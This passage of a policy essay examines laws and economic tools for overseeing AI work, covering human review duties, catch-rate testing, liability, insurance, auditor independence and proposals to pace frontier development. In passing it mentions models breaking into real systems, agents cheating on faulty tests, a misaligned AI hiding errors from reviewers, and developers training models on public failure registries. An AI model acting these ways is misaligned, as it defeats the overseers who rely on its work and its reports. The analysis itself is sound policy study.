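Enforcement is uncertain too. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, usually after giving the firm 60 days to fix the problem. Applicants can't sue under it. A federal court has temporarily barred the attorney general from starting enforcement, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). Mondaq's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, But The FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has suggested federal law may override Colorado's.

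Businesses have also objected to the detailed rules that Colorado's attorney general is drafting. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce calls some of the rules unworkable and asks for at least a year to comply once they are final. It also complains that Colorado hasn't estimated the cost of compliance. I think that complaint is fair, because nobody can tell whether a review is worth having without knowing both what it costs and how many errors it catches.

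A California health insurance law already in force, the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), allows only a licensed physician or other competent professional to deny or modify a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review* explains that AI can't make that decision alone. The rule covers denials but not approvals, which is sensible because insurers lose money when they wrongly approve a treatment and so have their own reason to be careful, whereas the patient bears most of the harm from a wrongful denial.

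But a doctor's signature doesn't prove that the doctor reviewed the case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of an algorithm, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. If a law requires only a signature, the cheapest way for a firm to comply is to have doctors sign with almost no review.

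### Can people do what the rules require?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies can do harm, because an agency may justify adopting a bad system by saying a person oversees it, then blame that person when it fails.

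His criticism applies beyond the EU and the United States. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries with similar but less specific rules. The criticism also applies to the duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this duty is hard to enforce, and that the law's focus on AI providers neglects design and working conditions as causes of the bias. A reviewer who knows about automation bias may still have too many cases to check each one carefully.

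Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that people can oversee it as planned, and then to get public approval. This would take time and money for every new use, and might block some systems that would make better decisions than the people they replaced. It would also stop agencies from claiming human oversight as a safeguard without testing it. Less drastic changes include giving reviewers more time or authority and measuring how many errors they catch.

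In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth suggests limiting how many AI systems one person supervises and keeping part of the working day free of oversight duties. He cites a survey of 1,488 workers in which those who did a lot of AI oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue. Article 26 of the AI Act requires firms using high-risk AI to choose overseers with competence, training and authority, so Hallsworth is too harsh when he says the Act doesn't specify whether overseers will have the skills they need. He makes the same criticism about attention and motivation, and he is right that a law can't guarantee attention.

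Hiring more reviewers may not prevent overload for long. *Flow-by-Flow* calculates that if the work needing review grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only 2.6 years. Some offices have faced much sharper increases. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

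*Flow-by-Flow* therefore proposes capping the work that enters review. An office would measure the load by counting things like pages and patent claims, so nobody would have to read an application to decide whether to let it in. Submitters who exceeded the cap might have to wait, for example. In simulations with assumed growth rates, this delayed overload by a median of three years compared with improving supervision alone. The cap would delay good applications as well as bad ones. A software company that capped its agents' output would also lose some of the speed it bought them for, so it would probably adopt a cap only if its rivals had to as well.

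**Authority.** A reviewer needs to be able to stop a decision without being penalized for it. If her company rewards her for finished work, she loses out whenever she objects. But giving her more authority can do harm when the AI is better than she is. Doctors' edits, for example, worsened more diagnoses by AMIE, a medical AI, than they improved. For most decisions, it is safer for her objection to trigger a second review than to be final.

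**Measured catch rates.** A regulator could plant errors and see how many the reviewer finds. A reviewer who normally catches 40% of such errors has about a 0.6% chance of missing ten in a row, so ten planted errors are usually enough to expose someone who isn't reading at all. In the software example, reading ten updates costs $200 of the engineer's time. The regulator would also have to include good updates, or the engineer could pass by rejecting everything.

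Telling a decent reviewer from a slightly better one is much harder. A reviewer who catches 40 of 100 planted errors could easily have a true catch rate of 30% to 50%. Her results are also weak evidence of how well she would catch errors that a misaligned AI hides deliberately.

A regulator that measures catch rates has less reason to insist that the checker is a person. In Anthropic's permission experiment, people rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands and an automatic check blocked 89%, so a law that required human approval instead of the automatic check would have made users less safe. A law could set a minimum catch rate and let the firm choose how to reach it. It could still require a person for some decisions for reasons other than accuracy, such as the public wanting someone to answer for them.

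Even well-designed duties would leave out much of the work that could lead to a catastrophe. Article 14 doesn't cover most software updates, and the rules in Colorado and California cover decisions that affect individuals. None of these rules requires anyone to understand the code an AI writes for its successor.

### Making firms pay for the damage

Liability instead leaves the firm free to decide what to check but makes errors more expensive, which increases its budget for checking. If an error costs a firm $2,000 in refunds and a court adds $8,000 in damages, a check that prevents 0.4% of updates from going wrong is worth $40 per update instead of $8.

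Liability works poorly for the largest disasters. In the software example, the company can't lose more than its $100 million, even if a court orders it to pay for $10 billion of damage. Legal scholars call such a firm *judgment-proof*.

The law could require the company to have more to lose. In that example, the engineer's check becomes worthwhile once the company has a little over $129 million at stake, so a rule that it must hold $130 million would be enough, even though this is barely 1% of the possible damage. If holding the additional $30 million costs the company 5% a year, and it releases 120,000 updates a year, the rule adds $12.50 to the cost of each update.

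Catalini and colleagues propose capital requirements of this kind, or compulsory liability insurance, for AI agents above a certain level of autonomy. The amount would rise with how much the firm uses AI and how much harm the AI could do. Insurance has the advantage of giving the insurer a reason to examine the firm's safeguards.

Compulsory insurance can also be too expensive to buy. If each update has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 billion in damage, the expected damage is $10,000 per update, or $1.2 billion a year for 120,000 updates. A company worth $100 million could not pay that premium, so the requirement would amount to a ban until the company made its updates safer. A ban would be right if the risk really is that high. But if the true chance is one in a billion, the fair premium is only $1.2 million a year. Nobody can tell one in a million from one in a billion by sampling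 a few thousand updates.

Pricing the risk might not bring the engineer back either. Suppose the company first sends each update to 1% of its customers, and this limits the worst damage to $100 million. The expected damage falls from $10,000 per update to $100. The engineer's check would then save $40 of that and $8 in ordinary errors, a total of $48, which is less than the $59.60 it costs. The company would keep the staged release and do without her. That is a good outcome if the staged release works, but it wouldn't catch a flaw that stays hidden until every customer has the update.

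### Developer or user?

A court also has to decide whether to blame the company that built the AI or the one that used it. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models this choice. For example, a doctor can choose a safe treatment or a risky one. An AI advises her, but its advice is sometimes a hallucination, a confident answer based on false information. She can pay to check the advice, which exposes some of the hallucinations.

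If the doctor is liable, she checks the AI's advice whenever the benefit to society justifies the effort. But the developer doesn't invest in accuracy, because customers can't see the investment and so won't pay more for it. If the developer is liable, it does invest, but the doctor may follow the advice too readily because somebody else will pay for the harm. Concern for her reputation may also lead a doctor who knows she won't check to avoid the AI altogether, and some patients then miss a risky treatment that would have helped them.

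Better checking by users can also make the AI itself worse. Suppose the risky treatment would harm half of all patients, at a cost of $10,000 each, and a hallucinating AI recommends it half the time. If doctors never check, making the AI reliable for one more patient in every 100 saves a developer who is liable for the harm an average of $25 per patient. If doctors' checks expose 40% of hallucinations, the same improvement saves only $15, so the developer has less reason to make it.

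De Chiara and colleagues conclude that users should be liable only when it is important to make them check, and that developers should be liable once the technology is accurate enough to go unchecked. For ordinary errors, this fits the case for deferring to a better system. It is less convincing for rare disasters, because their model assumes that the harm is a fixed amount and that whoever is liable can pay for it.

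They also consider a compromise in which the developer is liable if the user checked the AI's advice, and the user is liable if she didn't. This gives both sides something to lose, but a court has to find out whether she really checked. The records will usually show whether she clicked "approve" but not whether she read the advice carefully.

De Chiara and colleagues cite earlier work by Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier, which suggests making the manufacturer pay whatever the user can't. In the software example, the AI's developer would owe the remaining $9.9 billion. A large developer might be able to pay that, and it would have a strong reason to refuse customers who used its AI recklessly. But no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

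Existing law divides liability for harm from AI in several ways. The EU has extended its strict product liability to software and AI, so an injured person must prove that the product was defective but not that anyone was careless. Member states were due to apply the new rules to products sold after 9 December 2026. The EU withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue firms that use AI. In Colorado, courts will divide liability for AI discrimination between developer and user according to fault, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that neither can use a contract to shift its share to the other. Otherwise, a powerful developer could make its customers promise to pay for its mistakes.

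### What insurers will cover

By 2026 some insurers were trying to avoid AI risks while others were selling cover for them. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from business policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An exclusion makes the insured firm bear the loss itself. This gives the firm more reason to check its AI's work if it could afford the loss, but not if the loss would bankrupt it.

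Other insurers see a business opportunity. In 2025 the startup Armilla began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. Armilla must first assess how well the system works, so it has a reason to measure the error rate, which many firms don't know.

Insurers have particular trouble when copies of the same model make the same mistake. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim this year. If the claims are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 100 of them, costing $100 million, and will hardly ever see more than 130. If all the firms use one model and a single flaw would affect them all, the average cost is the same, but there is a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. That might bankrupt an insurer that could easily pay the unrelated claims.

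Catalini and colleagues accept that private insurers may be unable to cover the worst effects of very capable AI. They want governments to make the remaining risks insurable by requiring standard incident reports and records that auditors can examine. That would help with errors that happen often enough to be counted, but much less with a disaster that has never happened, because insurers have no past claims from which to calculate a premium. Governments sometimes act as the insurer of last resort for such risks, as they do for nuclear accidents, but then taxpayers bear the loss and the firm again has too little reason to be careful.

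### Paying for checks that benefit everyone

A firm that discovers a flaw in a widely used AI model has little reason to tell its rivals. Suppose finding the flaw costs $50,000 and knowing about it would save each of 1,000 firms $500. Together the firms would save ten times the cost of the search, but no firm would pay for it alone.

Catalini and colleagues want governments to pay for shared tests, registries of failures, and simulators where people can practise judging work that AI now does. They also want governments to pay independent experts to attack widely used systems and publish the results. Firms whose systems are easier to oversee could get some protection from lawsuits. Wu presented a shorter version at the California town hall in July 2026, where she recommended funding verification as a public good and pricing the risk of unchecked work.

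These measures would make checking cheaper for every firm, which would give firms more reason to check without putting careful ones at a disadvantage. But they would have a limited effect when the AI is highly accurate. In the software example, even a free check made the updates worse, so a subsidy that only made the engineer cheaper would be wasted. The money would have to pay for checks that catch more errors, or for finding out which checks do.

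Public tests also become less useful over time, because developers can train their next model on a public registry of failures. A good score then shows only that the model has learned those cases. A public body would have to keep some tests secret and continually write new ones. Catalini and colleagues don't estimate what their programme would cost.

### Outside auditors and who pays them

An outside auditor could tell customers and regulators how well a firm checks its AI, which would make it harder for the firm to charge for checks it doesn't do. According to National Law Review's *Colorado's Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026), an Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires certain large developers of the most advanced AI to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and, from 2028, undergo annual independent audits. New models arrive every few months, so an annual audit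 could easily miss a whole generation of them.

An auditor who depends on the audited firm for next year's fee has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit. In an experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund, and remeasured a sample of their readings. Auditors under this system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

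AI audits could work the same way, with developers paying a levy into a fund and a regulator choosing the auditor. The levy would probably be small compared with what these companies spend on computing. Measurement is the greater difficulty, because AI auditors have no equivalent of a pollution meter. They have to judge whether a safety argument is convincing, and they depend on the company for much of the evidence, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. Paying auditors independently would remove one source of bias but wouldn't give them access or better tests.

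Few organisations that buy AI can test it properly themselves. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* recommends that British police stop using general-purpose AI in operations until there is adequate evidence, and that an independent national body produce that evidence. Sharing one body would cost much less than having every police force run its own tests. During the pause, officers would lose whatever time the AI would have saved them, which is hard to estimate before it is tested.

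### Slowing down together

Duties, liability and audits mostly affect one firm at a time. Some AI company employees want governments to limit the race itself. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Developing the tools would cost little compared with a pause, and a slowdown is much easier to agree on if each side can check whether the other is complying.

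In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he outlined a law for the leading developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

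How much time a company loses by waiting to use a new model depends on how much that model speeds up research. During a 90-day wait, the company can continue with its old model. If the new model would have doubled its research speed, the company could have done the same work in 45 days, so it loses 45 days. If the new model would have made research ten times faster, the work would have taken nine days, so the company loses 81. The wait therefore delays research most when AI is improving fastest, which is also when people most need time to look for faults.

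A company that waited alone would lose ground to its rivals, but under Amodei's plan they would all have to wait, so each would keep roughly its place. The evaluators inside the companies matter because outsiders can't easily tell which model is writing a company's research code. The plan would be weaker against developers in countries that don't adopt it, and a government might tolerate less delay if it feared that a rival state was catching up.

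Ninety days might also be too short. Anthropic took about seven months to find one of the incidents in which its models broke into real systems. A wait helps only if people use it to run tests that could reveal serious faults, and if somebody has the power to extend it when the tests reveal one.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December, meaning that established companies were trying to shape the rules in their own favour. This suspicion is reasonable. If testing and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend 20%.

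But companies caught in a harmful race would also ask for a rule that binds them all. In the two-firm game, both firms earn more if something forces both to check, so we can't tell from companies' support for regulation whether they want safety, protection from competitors, or both. Looking at who each rule would hurt is more useful. The wait would fall mainly on companies with the strongest models, so it would be an odd way for them to protect their lead. Compulsory testing could hurt smaller companies much more, unless the law exempted them or paid for the tests.

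Catalini and colleagues call slowing automation a futile goal because firms and countries have such strong reasons to continue. They would prefer that democracies bar AI services from their markets unless the services meet checkable safety standards. This would give foreign developers a reason to comply without a treaty, but it would also make AI more expensive and might cause trade disputes. It would have less effect on military systems or on models that companies use only for their own research, because developers don't sell those to anyone.

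On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a broader international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham indicated that these international principles should come before a British AI law.

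Signing such a compact would require very little of governments, and for the same reason it might change very little. A promise to keep humans in control could mean anything from measuring how many AI errors reviewers catch to having a person click "approve". The compact would begin to affect competition if governments agreed on what counts as control, let others inspect their developers, and accepted a penalty for breaking the rules.

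### A company's rules for its own models

Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published in September 2026, is meant to make the models themselves easier to control. THE Journal reported that it ranks human control above capability, autonomy and task completion. The models would have to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

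If models followed the code, unchecked work would be less dangerous. For example, an agent that couldn't pass a faulty test without cheating would report the problem and stop. But Microsoft's customers would be left with more unfinished tasks. If an agent stopped on 2% of 10,000 tasks, and each stop took a person 15 minutes to deal with, the customer would need 50 hours of staff time. Some customers would prefer a rival's model that always finished, even if it sometimes cheated.

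The code gives customers no new reason to check the AI's work, and it doesn't restrain rival developers. It might reduce checking, because customers who believe a model always puts human control first will see less need to watch it. To find out whether a trained model really follows the code, Microsoft would have to test it in situations where breaking the rules helps it succeed.
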